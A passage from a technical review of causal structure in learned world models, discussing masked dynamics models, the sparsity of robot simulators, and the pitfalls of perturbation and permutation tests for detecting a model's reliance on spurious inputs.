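The figure of 0.53 comes from one of those layouts, a stretched room whose lower half the models had never seen. It covers only the cases in which the agents observed part of the state, and only the part of the room that the training data covered. It is therefore not evidence that the mask helps a model extrapolate to new places, although the main text presents it that way. When the models received the full state, the mask worsened their predictions in this layout.

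Another of the seven layouts provides much better evidence for the mask. Ghosh left the room unchanged but swapped the states of the doors, so that the blue one was open and the red one closed, which breaks the order the task requires. Every model predicted the doors badly, but for the agents' states the masked model's error was 0.03 and the dense model's was 2.37. The unfamiliar door states had spoiled the dense model's predictions about the agents, even though a door affects an agent only when the agent tries to pass through it. An average over all state variables would hide this difference, because the errors for the doors are so much larger.

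The mask explains only part of the masked model's advantage over the dense model. The masked model's error in this layout was 0.18 times the dense model's at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.001 times at $\sigma = 0.5$. The mask hardly changed with $\sigma$, so most of that improvement must come from what the network learned from more varied actions.

The altered layouts also show that a relative loss of accuracy can mislead. For three layouts that rearranged the room, Ghosh divided each model's error by its own error in the original room. The median ratio was 1.9 for models trained at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 5.3 for those trained at $\sigma = 0.99$. If the ratio measured missing causal structure, the models trained on the most varied data would have learned the least, yet the most accurate graphs came from that same data. Random actions gave the models more experience of the original room, but none of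 the new coordinates. The ratio may also exaggerate the difference, since a small absolute increase is enough to multiply a very small error by five.

In another layout, an agent that walked into a wall reappeared on the opposite side of the room. None of the models could have learned this rule, so they had the wrong mechanism, but their average errors stayed about the same, probably because the agent hit a wall in few of the tested steps.

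### A causal module and its training schedule

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) report larger benefits from causal structure. They add a module that organises the latent variables according to a learned causal graph, and place it between the encoder and the dynamics predictor. To test a model, they change one variable in the simulator, such as the position of a body, and simulate the next observation. The model must then pick the encoding of that observation from a set of candidates.

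The largest gains came in a simulation of three bodies attracting each other through gravity, where a graph neural network ranked the correct future first in 11% of cases without the module and 41% with it. Across eight base models and four environments, scores were higher with the module in 21 of 32 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in one. One model's score in the chemistry environment fell from 52.6% to 35.9%.

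A second measure, the mean reciprocal rank, shows what the models were getting wrong. It averages scores of 1 when the correct future is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, 1/3 when it is third and so on. For the graph network without the module, the mean was 0.535. If the correct future had come second whenever it wasn't first, the mean would have been 0.555, so it must nearly always have been in the top two. The future most often ranked above it was probably the one without the intervention, since the test pairs the two. If so, the original model mostly predicted as if nobody had intervened, and the improved model still did so more than half the time.

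Ding and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. On the gravity task, another graph network scored 11.5% on its own, 31% with the full method, and 27.7% with everything except the causal module. About five sixths of the gain remained without the module, so most of it must have come from the other changes to training. But on ordinary prediction, removing the module lowered the score from 91% to 80%.

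The size of these effects also depends heavily on the training details. In the main results, what appears to be the same network with the module scores 15%, about half the score in the later experiment. The gains are real evidence that the combined method helps with interventions, but only weak evidence that the learned graph is the reason.

### How sparse are robot dynamics?

A mask is most useful when each variable depends on only a few others. In Wang and colleagues' chemical environment, positions are guaranteed never to affect colours. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) checked whether each variable in eight standard simulated robot tasks also depends on only a few others.

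They used a simulator that can compute derivatives. For each pair of variables, they calculated how much a tiny change in one would alter the other's next value, and collected the results in a matrix called the Jacobian:

$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial s^j_{t+1}}{\partial s^i_t}.$$

If variable $i$ never affects variable $j$, this entry is zero in every state. A zero in one state doesn't show that $i$ never affects $j$, because it may do so in another state.

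In four of the eight tasks, no entry was zero throughout the data. In the other four, between 5.25% and 18.75% of the entries were always zero, but none of these were entries for actions. These percentages are upper limits on the true sparsity, because the data came from trained agents and an influence could appear in a state that they never visited.

Judging by the counts, the missing influences seem to come from symmetry. The simulated cheetah and walker each have 18 state variables and 17 entries that are always zero, as expected if the robot's position along the track affected none of the other 17 variables. A two-jointed arm has four variables and three zero entries, which would fit a base angle that doesn't affect the other three. A swimmer has 16 variables and 30 zero entries, which would fit two position coordinates that each affect none of the other 15 variables. A correct mask for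 such tasks would therefore block little besides the robot's location or heading.

Many more influences disappear temporarily. In a task where a robotic finger turns an object, some entries were zero for 85% of the steps, because the finger affects the object only when they touch. These patterns typically lasted several steps and changed at contact. A fixed mask has to leave such inputs open all the time, as in Hwang and colleagues' experiments.

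Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks on the same data. The networks' Jacobians had far fewer zeros than the true ones, even when the training loss compared the two directly. Penalizing the size of the entries produced more zeros but made the predictions less accurate. However, the researchers counted an entry as zero only if it was below one millionth, and a slightly larger entry may be harmless in practice. The missing zeros show that the networks aren't exactly sparse, but a perturbation test is still needed to find out whether the extra dependences matter.

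These tasks also include variables only for the robot and the object it handles. A real kitchen contains hundreds of things that a given push won't affect, so sparsity may be much more common in a cluttered scene than inside a robot's body.

### Predicting that nothing moves

A model of a cluttered scene can look accurate because most of the scene stays still. In *Modeling What Changes*, Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026) built a simulation in which a pusher moves boxes on a table. Their sparse model first predicts whether each box will move, then predicts the displacement of the boxes it expects to move and copies the old positions of the rest. The dense model predicts every box's new position directly.

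The comparison also includes a baseline that always predicts no change. The table gives the average error per box. The one-step figures come from a single training run, and the twenty-step figures for the learned models are averages over three runs.

| Boxes and steps ahead | Dense model | Sparse model | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes, 1 step | 0.318 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| 8 boxes, 1 step | 0.354 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
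| 5 boxes, 20 steps | 1.097 | 0.293 | 0.180 |
| 8 boxes, 20 steps | 1.170 | 0.182 | 0.108 |

With eight boxes, the sparse model's one-step error was about a quarter of the dense model's. The last column shows that this improvement came from leaving still boxes where they were. For the boxes that moved, its error was 0.466, compared with 0.470 for a baseline that predicts no movement. Over twenty steps, it was worse than the baseline.

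A simple way to include the baseline is to report

$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{no change}}},$$

where $E$ is the average error. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting no change. For the moving boxes in the eight-box scene, the sparse model scores about 0.01. For all the boxes over twenty steps it scores −0.69.

Perturbation tests need this comparison because a model that always predicts no change is perfectly stable, just like one that always answers zero in the gauge example. A sparse model could pass a stability test for the same reason, without having learned how a push moves a box. Thakkar and colleagues found that giving the sparse model correct information about which boxes would move barely reduced its error on those boxes, so its weakness was in predicting how far and in what direction they moved.

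The planning results fit this explanation. A planner using the true simulator always pushed the box to its goal. With the sparse model, it succeeded in 23% of attempts. Random actions succeeded in 15%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The planner never succeeded with the dense model.

### Recovering the variables from images

The graphs in these experiments describe variables that a simulator provides. A model that works from images has to learn its own variables, and the training data affect whether they match the real ones. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied this for LeJEPA, the method LeWM builds on, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar outputs for related images, such as nearby video frames, while pushing the outputs towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

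Suppose the true variables are independent, have normal distributions with variance 1, and all change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise. A variable's values in the two images then have a correlation of $\rho$. For a purely quadratic function of the variables the correlation is $\rho^2$, for a cubic one $\rho^3$, and so on. If the linear part of an encoder's output accounts for a share $w_1$ of its variance, the quadratic part for $w_2$ and so on, the correlation between its outputs is

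$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

The two sides are equal only if the output is entirely linear. With $\rho = 0.9$, for example, an output that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. The best encoder therefore recovers the true variables, though it may rotate or reflect them. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent variables and similar noise, only normally distributed variables guarantee this result.

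They tested the theory on images of a simulated two-joint arm. They trained one encoder on pairs of images that followed the formula above, with joint angles drawn from normal distributions. They trained another on frames from recordings of an agent moving the arm toward goals. The table gives the $R^2$ for linearly predicting the angles from each encoder's output, and the output from the angles.

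| Training pairs | Output from angles | First angle from output | Second angle from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 | 0.95 (both angles) | 0.95 (both angles) |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise that the total $R^2$ never rose above 0.5 with goal-directed data. That figure describes how well the angles predict the encoder's output. A probe does the reverse, predicting the angles from the encoder's output. In that direction, the best encoder still gave an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for each angle, so it had distorted the angles but not lost them.

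With frames only one or two steps apart, however, it lost the second angle almost completely. This may be because the second angle changes faster. At a gap of two frames, the correlation between frames was 0.999 for the first angle and 0.996 for the second. If the angles were normally distributed, a quadratic function of the first would have a correlation of $0.999^2 = 0.998$, which is still higher than the second angle's. Training could then favour storing the first angle twice, once as a quadratic function, over storing the second. The moving-dot experiment had a more extreme version of this problem, in which the model stored a fixed background instead of the dot.

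The goal-directed data differed from the theory in several ways. The angles weren't normally distributed, changed at different speeds, and wrapped around at the joint limits. The experiment shows that the same arm and training method can produce a good or a poor set of variables depending on the behaviour policy, but because of these differences, it doesn't show that pursuing goals was harmful in itself. In planning, straight lines between start and goal in the first encoder's output corresponded to nearly direct movements of the arm, while the second encoder's lines led to detours.

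Even perfect recovery up to a rotation leaves the causal graph uncertain. Suppose two variables don't affect each other, with $z_1' = 0.9 z_1$ and $z_2' = 0.5 z_2$, and the encoder returns $h_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_2 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$h_1' = 0.7\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_2.$$

The predictor has to use $h_2$ to predict $h_1$, although the real variables don't influence each other. If a researcher perturbs $h_2$ and the prediction of $h_1$ changes, the model is working correctly. A fairer test is to change the real variable in the simulator and encode the new image.

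### Finding the steps that caused a loss

A drop in performance over a whole episode may come from only a few moments. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example from Pong. A policy scored 21 in the normal game and 15 in a version where the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the 15 blackout steps, 536 and 1311, caused the lower score. The effect appeared more than 50 steps later, so looking for unusual frames just before a lost point would have missed the cause.

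Their experiments don't involve a trained world model. The normal game stands in for the world model and the game with blackouts for the real environment. To find the responsible steps, they replay the episode with the normal game's behaviour at some steps and see how the score changes. Write $f(Z)$ for the points recovered by repairing a set of steps $Z$. Each step $t$ then receives a Shapley value, which averages the benefit of repairing it over the possible sets of other repairs:

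$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The values add up to the points recovered by repairing every step.

The average is useful when errors interact. Suppose two blackouts occur in one rally and either alone would make the policy miss the ball. Repairing only one recovers nothing, so testing one step at a time would show no effect from either. Repairing both recovers one point, and each blackout gets a Shapley value of half a point.

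An exact calculation for about 1,750 steps would need $2^{1750}$ sets, so Li and colleagues search in stages. They divide the episode into two blocks, calculate the value of each, and discard any block whose value is close to zero. They keep dividing the remaining blocks and reach individual steps after 11 rounds. This works if only a few steps are responsible and their effects are in the same direction. If one error loses a point and another in the same block wins one, they can cancel, and the search may discard both.

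Once a repair changes the course of the game, the recording no longer shows what the real environment would have done next, so the method uses the world model to continue the game. An early repair may then also receive credit for avoiding later errors. If the world model is learned and has faults, those faults affect the calculation.

The result identifies when the error occurred but not which variable caused it. In Pong, the researchers already knew that a blackout was the only thing wrong at step 536. With a learned model, they would still have to perturb the inputs at that step one at a time to find out whether the error came from a nuisance variable, a poorly learned collision or missing information.

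## Where perturbation tests mislead

Perturbing a model's inputs one at a time can lead to the wrong conclusion even if the researcher runs the test correctly. Some problems come from the inputs the test creates, and others from what the researcher doesn't know about the environment.

### Inputs that cannot occur

A robot arm's joint angles determine where its hand is. If a researcher shuffles the elbow angle across samples but leaves the hand's position unchanged, many of the resulting inputs describe poses the arm can't take. Each angle and each position occurred in training, but these combinations didn't, so the model has to extrapolate.

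Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that receives a patient's sex and pregnancy status. Permuting pregnancy status makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

They also show how such inputs can make an irrelevant variable look important. They generated data in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second variable, $x_2$, had no effect on the outcome but was correlated with $x_1$ at 0.9. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed $x_1$. Where one variable was high and the other low, there were almost no data, so each tree used samples from one end or the other of the diagonal along which the data lay. The predictions there also depended on $x_2$, and permutation puts many test points there.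 A hundred neural networks trained on such data disagreed more the further the inputs were from the data, and this scatter also raises the error after permutation.

The forest responds to $x_2$ in those empty regions, so it depends on $x_2$ unnecessarily. This does not mean that the dependence affects its predictions for inputs that can occur.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend unrestricted replacement. They separate an object's true properties from the numbers a program receives. The elbow can't bend without moving the hand, but anyone can give the program a new elbow angle with the old hand position. To learn how the program uses the angle, we should change it without adjusting the other inputs. In one of their examples, two inputs are always equal and the program returns the first. An attribution method that respects the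 correlation gives the second input some of the credit even though the program ignores it, while unrestricted replacement gives it none.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds settings that favour each approach. When the aim was scientific discovery, replacement that respected the correlations recovered more of the true features from a sparse linear model. Unrestricted replacement is the better starting point for testing a world model for unnecessary dependence, because the question is about the model, but the size of the resulting loss can be almost meaningless.

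Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a regression with interactions between pairs of variables to 506 records of Boston house prices, and it explained about 92% of the variation in test data. Permuting a zoning variable raised the model's squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price gives a squared error of about 84. When they restricted the permutation to realistic combinations of values, the error rose by 0.72. The restriction mattered less for a neural network and hardly at all for a random forest, so the distortion depends on how a model extrapolates.

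### Keeping the combinations realistic

Conditional permutation avoids such inputs by swapping values only between matching samples. Exact matches are rare with continuous variables, so Borgonovo and colleagues use an approximation. They use the ranks of each variable's values to convert it to a normal scale, then predict the variable of interest from the others. Next, they shuffle the prediction errors between samples, add them back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale. They prove that the new samples follow the original distribution if the data fit a Gaussian copula, a model that builds the dependence between variables from a joint normal distribution.

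A different approximation in the same paper gave 54 for the zoning variable instead of 0.72. Because "importance under realistic combinations" can vary this greatly with the method, a report should name the method it used.

Conditional permutation couldn't detect a model's reliance on the gauge when the gauge matched the push exactly, and it still can't when the match is looser. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.9, and the predictor gives each a weight of 0.5. Its error is 0.05 on ordinary data, 0.5 after unrestricted permutation, and still 0.05 after conditional permutation. Once we know the push, the gauge adds no information about the outcome, so a replacement reading drawn for the same push has the same relationship to the outcome as the original. Conditional permutation therefore leaves any model's average error unchanged, however heavily the model uses the gauge, as long as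 the other inputs contain everything relevant to the outcome.

*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes a related property as a strength. A researcher can detect that a variable carries no extra information with either a good model or a good way of drawing replacements, and doesn't need both. This helps scientists decide which measurements matter. But someone testing for unnecessary dependence wants a bad model to fail, and if the replacements are good, the model's average error won't show that dependence.

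Looking at changed predictions instead of error helps somewhat. For a linear model with weight $w$ on a variable of variance 1, the mean squared change in the prediction is

$$2w^2(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the variable's correlation with the one other variable it depends on. With $w = 0.5$ this is 0.5 at $\rho = 0$, 0.095 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $\rho = 0.99$. The weight is the same in all three cases, but the test has less and less room to move the variable.

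Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, derive the same factor of $1-\rho^2$ and consider this loss of sensitivity as serious as extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional methods over unrestricted ones, but Zhu and Apley point out that someone may later control the correlated variables separately, and then the full weight matters. This argument is strong when the model will guide a robot, because the robot's actions can break correlations in the training data. Zhu and Apley's method makes small changes near recorded samples and adds up the effects along paths through the data. For a linear model, its result depends only on the variable's weight and spread.

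Conditional permutation may still make the model extrapolate when the permuted variable depends on many others. Few samples match on all of those others, so the researcher has to permute within groups of samples that differ considerably.

Retraining without the variable, or with its values shuffled, avoids impossible inputs. Hooker and Mentch retrained with shuffled values on hourly bicycle rental data. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because variables such as the season could replace it. As with the gauge, though, retraining doesn't measure how much the existing model relies on the variable.

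### A control of the same size

Another way to separate unfamiliarity from dependence on a particular variable is to make a second change that is just as unfamiliar. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) uses this idea to check permutation scores for random forests. Before training, it adds an input of random numbers, independent of everything else. It then permutes each real input and measures how far the altered samples are from the training samples that determine the forest's predictions. If permuting a real input moves the samples further away than permuting the random one, the forest is extrapolating and its score for that input is suspect.

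In simulated data, the test clearly detected two variables with a correlation of 0.75, giving p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002. Variables with a correlation of 0.25 mostly gave p-values between about 0.3 and 0.8, and their permutation scores were hardly inflated. The test stopped working as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250, because all the distances became similar. The latent states of image-based world models often have hundreds of entries, so the test would probably fail on them too.

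A researcher could adapt the idea to a range shift by training the world model with an extra input of random numbers that has the same spread as the gauge. The researcher would then move the gauge and the random input five standard deviations from their averages in separate tests. If both shifts do about the same damage, the model is sensitive to any input outside its range, not just the gauge. If shifting the gauge does far more damage, its correlation with the push in training is a better explanation. The object positions in Wang and colleagues' chemical environment were in effect random inputs of this kind, and the results there showed that a large loss doesn't require a correlation.

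This control needs a new training run. For an existing model, the researcher can instead change a real cause until the input is as far from the training data as it was when the spurious feature was changed, then compare the model's prediction with the simulator's. If the model predicts the effect of an unusually hard push correctly but fails with an equally unusual gauge reading, its problem is specific to the gauge. Matching the two changes is harder for images, because changes of the same size in pixels may hide very different amounts of information.

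### The flag and the wind

An unseen wind moves both a flag and a ball. The flag doesn't push the ball, but it is the model's only clue to where the ball will go, just as the clock was the only clue to the hidden lock.

Let $w$ be the strength of the wind, with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the ball moves by exactly $w$. The flag shows $w + e$, where $e$ is independent flutter with variance 0.25. The best linear prediction of the ball's movement is 0.8 times the flag reading. The table compares its mean squared error with that of a model that ignores the flag and always predicts 0. For the last column, someone holds the flag at random positions with the same spread as before but independent of the wind.

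| Model | Flag moves freely | Someone sets the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the flag | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Ignores the flag | 1 | 1 |

A perturbation test produces only the right-hand column, where the model that uses the flag looks worse. But if someone holds the flag in a fraction $h$ of cases, that model's average error is $0.2 + 1.6h$, so it is still the better model as long as people hold the flag less than half the time.

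Whether relying on the flag is a fault depends on what the model can observe and what it is used for. If the inputs include an accurate wind measurement, the flag adds no information and the model relies on it unnecessarily. If the model can see a hand holding the flag and still predicts from it, it hasn't learned when the flag is a valid clue. If the model only observes and forecasts, it is correct to use a flag that is moving freely.

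The most worrying case is a planning robot that can reach the flag. The model may predict that turning the flag will move the ball, and the planner may then turn the flag to move the ball.

People make this mistake too. Zhu and Apley retell a story in which sailors learned that citrus juice prevented scurvy, but boiled juice didn't work. The hidden cause of the protection was vitamin C, which boiling destroys.

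The link can also change without anyone changing the visible variable. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity, which the car doesn't observe, causes this pattern. If a special event fills the roads at night, a driving policy that learned to associate darkness with light traffic may fail. To test for this, a researcher needs to change the hidden cause as well as the brightness of the image.

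### When one input covers for another

Suppose the robot has several gauges that all matched the push exactly in training. The three predictors below all have zero training error. "Together" means the researcher applies the same shuffle to both gauges, so they still match each other but not the push.

| Prediction | Error, one gauge shuffled | Error, two gauges shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| Average of two gauges | 0.5 | 2 |
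| Median of three gauges | 0 | 2 |
| Push + 5 × (first gauge − second gauge) | 50 | 0 |

The second predictor uses only gauges, yet it passes every test that changes one gauge at a time, however extreme the new reading, because the other two gauges still agree and their shared reading is the median. If a power fault later disturbs two gauges in the same way, the prediction will be wrong. Shuffling the third predictor's gauges together changes nothing because their contributions cancel, but a fault in one gauge changes the prediction greatly. A thorough test therefore needs to change gauges both separately and together.

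Retraining can also miss a model's reliance on redundant inputs. If the researcher removes one of three identical gauges, a new model can use the other two and lose no accuracy. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or permuting pairs of variables and then retraining, because the two separate scores don't determine a pair's joint importance.

Testing every combination of variables quickly becomes impractical. The ten objects in the chemical environment have 20 coordinates, which form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Wang and colleagues changed all the positions at once, so that the others couldn't mask a model's dependence on any one position, but this doesn't identify which position the model depended on. A practical compromise is to group variables that could fail together, such as sensors on one cable, and test each group as well as its members.

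### Testing without a list of variables

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which variables are nuisances and can set them, which is usually true in a simulator. But a camera image doesn't come with a list of variables, and each entry of a latent state may mix several variables.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a property and a program's input. A researcher can alter an image, which is the input, without altering the scene, for example by painting a wall blue in a saved photograph. The correct prediction stays the same, so this requires an image editor rather than a simulator. But the edit may leave the old colour in reflections and shadows, so a useful control is an edit that changes nothing of interest, such as repainting the wall in nearly its original colour.

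A researcher who doesn't know what to suspect can start with broad changes. Replacing everything outside the workspace shows whether the model depends on any of it. If it does, restoring half of the background at a time narrows the search, but this can fail when the model can use either of two regions, as happened with the gauges. The search can only find dependencies on things that someone thought to replace. For example, it wouldn't reveal a dependence on the time of day if all the photographs came from one morning.

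On a real robot, a researcher can repaint the wall but can't restart from exactly the same state. The researcher therefore has to compare averages over many attempts with and without the change, run in random order. This takes more attempts than many studies run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 90 attempts in each condition.

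With recorded data, the researcher can still change a model's inputs and see how its predictions respond, but the log may not show the correct response. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives two conditions for the log to show it. The log must contain the action in question in similar situations, and whoever chose the actions must not have used relevant information that the log leaves out.

For example, suppose a block moves a distance equal to the force of the push divided by its mass. Half the blocks have mass 1 and half have mass 2, but they all look the same. A person who can feel the difference pushes light blocks with force 1 and heavy ones with force 2. Every recorded push moves a block a distance of 1, so a model trained on this data will learn that pushing harder makes no difference. If the person chose the force without regard to mass, pushes with force 1 would move the blocks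 0.75 on average, and pushes with force 2 would move them 1.5.

Held-out data from the same log would not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the hidden mass alone does not cause it. If the pushes had not depended on mass, the model's predictions for individual blocks would have been uncertain, but its estimate of the average effect of pushing harder would have been correct. The remedies they list include choosing some actions at random and recording the private information that guided the others.

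A small amount of experimenting may be enough. Yu constructs a family of environments in which any learner that has only recorded demonstrations must choose badly in at least one, even if the number of demonstrations is unlimited. A single informative experiment allows the learner to choose correctly in all of them. With the blocks, one hard push on a light block would show that force matters, because the block would move a distance of 2.

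### What would have happened this time

A world model that predicts the correct probability of each outcome for every action may still fail to predict what a different action would have caused on a particular occasion.

Yang and colleagues prove this with two small models. Let $U$ be a standard normal disturbance. In the first model, the next state is $U$ whether the robot takes action $a$ or $a'$. In the second, it is $U$ after $a$ and $-U$ after $a'$. Flipping the sign of a standard normal variable doesn't change its distribution, so both models give the same distribution over next states for each action.

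| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Next state after $a$ | $U$ | $U$ |
| Next state after $a'$ | $U$ | $-U$ |
| Effect of switching from $a$ to $a'$ | 0 | $-2U$ |

If the robot took action $a$ and the next state was 1.5, the first model implies that $a'$ would also have led to 1.5, while the second implies −1.5. Each trial shows the outcome of only one action, so we can't tell the models apart from any number of recorded trials. Randomising the actions doesn't help either, because both models predict the same probabilities.

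The average effect of switching is 0 in both models, so we might guess that $a'$ would have produced the outcome we saw after $a$. This guess is always right in the first model but has a mean squared error of 4 in the second. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, the mean squared error from using the average effect equals the variance of the individual effects.

A trial counts as a success if the next state is above zero. Both actions succeed half the time in both models. Switching actions never turns a success into a failure in the first model, but it does in half of all trials in the second. Success rates alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a different push would have saved a particular glass.

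A planner that chooses the action with the best average outcome doesn't face this problem, because averages depend only on each action's outcome probabilities. The limit also applies only when $U$ can't be measured. If $U$ is the block's unevenness and a researcher can measure it before the push, trying $a'$ on a block with a known value will show which model is right.

A simulator can repeat a run with the same random numbers and a different action, which appears to avoid the limit. If the physics is deterministic once the state is fixed, the difference between the two runs is a real property of the simulated world. But if the random numbers stand for unknown disturbances, that difference depends on how the programmer used them. One programmer could write the first model and another the second, and real recordings of single actions would support both equally well.

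Yang and colleagues propose a model that infers hidden conditions, such as mass, friction and the disturbance, from what happened, and then predicts the result of another action under those conditions. Their proof implies that these predictions must depend on the structure they assume. They describe simulator experiments to test the model but report no results.

### Perturbations nobody tried

A model that passes 50 out of 50 randomly chosen perturbations could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% upper confidence limit. That limit applies only to perturbations chosen in the same way, not to larger changes or changes of a different kind.

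Suppose the gauge readings in training lay between −3 and 3, and the model ignores the gauge unless it reads above 4. Shuffling the readings never takes them past 4, and adding a little noise almost never does, so the model passes both tests. But it fails most of the time when the gauge reads around 5. Hooker and Mentch raise the same concern about methods that measure a model's response to tiny changes near recorded data, since these methods can miss a threshold far from every sample.

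Larger random disturbances don't solve this in general. Ding, Shi and colleagues compared a policy prepared for the worst change of a given size in the environment's transition probabilities, whatever the source, with one prepared for changes in the hidden common cause. They proved that in some environments, if the hidden cause can shift far enough, the first policy's worst-case total reward is at least $T/8$ lower than the second's, where $T$ is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1. This holds for every size of general change the first policy is prepared for.

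That result concerns policies, but testers of world models face the same difficulty, which is why the theorem on robust agents requires such a large family of shifts. No amount of noise added to the pixels of a daytime street image will produce heavy traffic at night.
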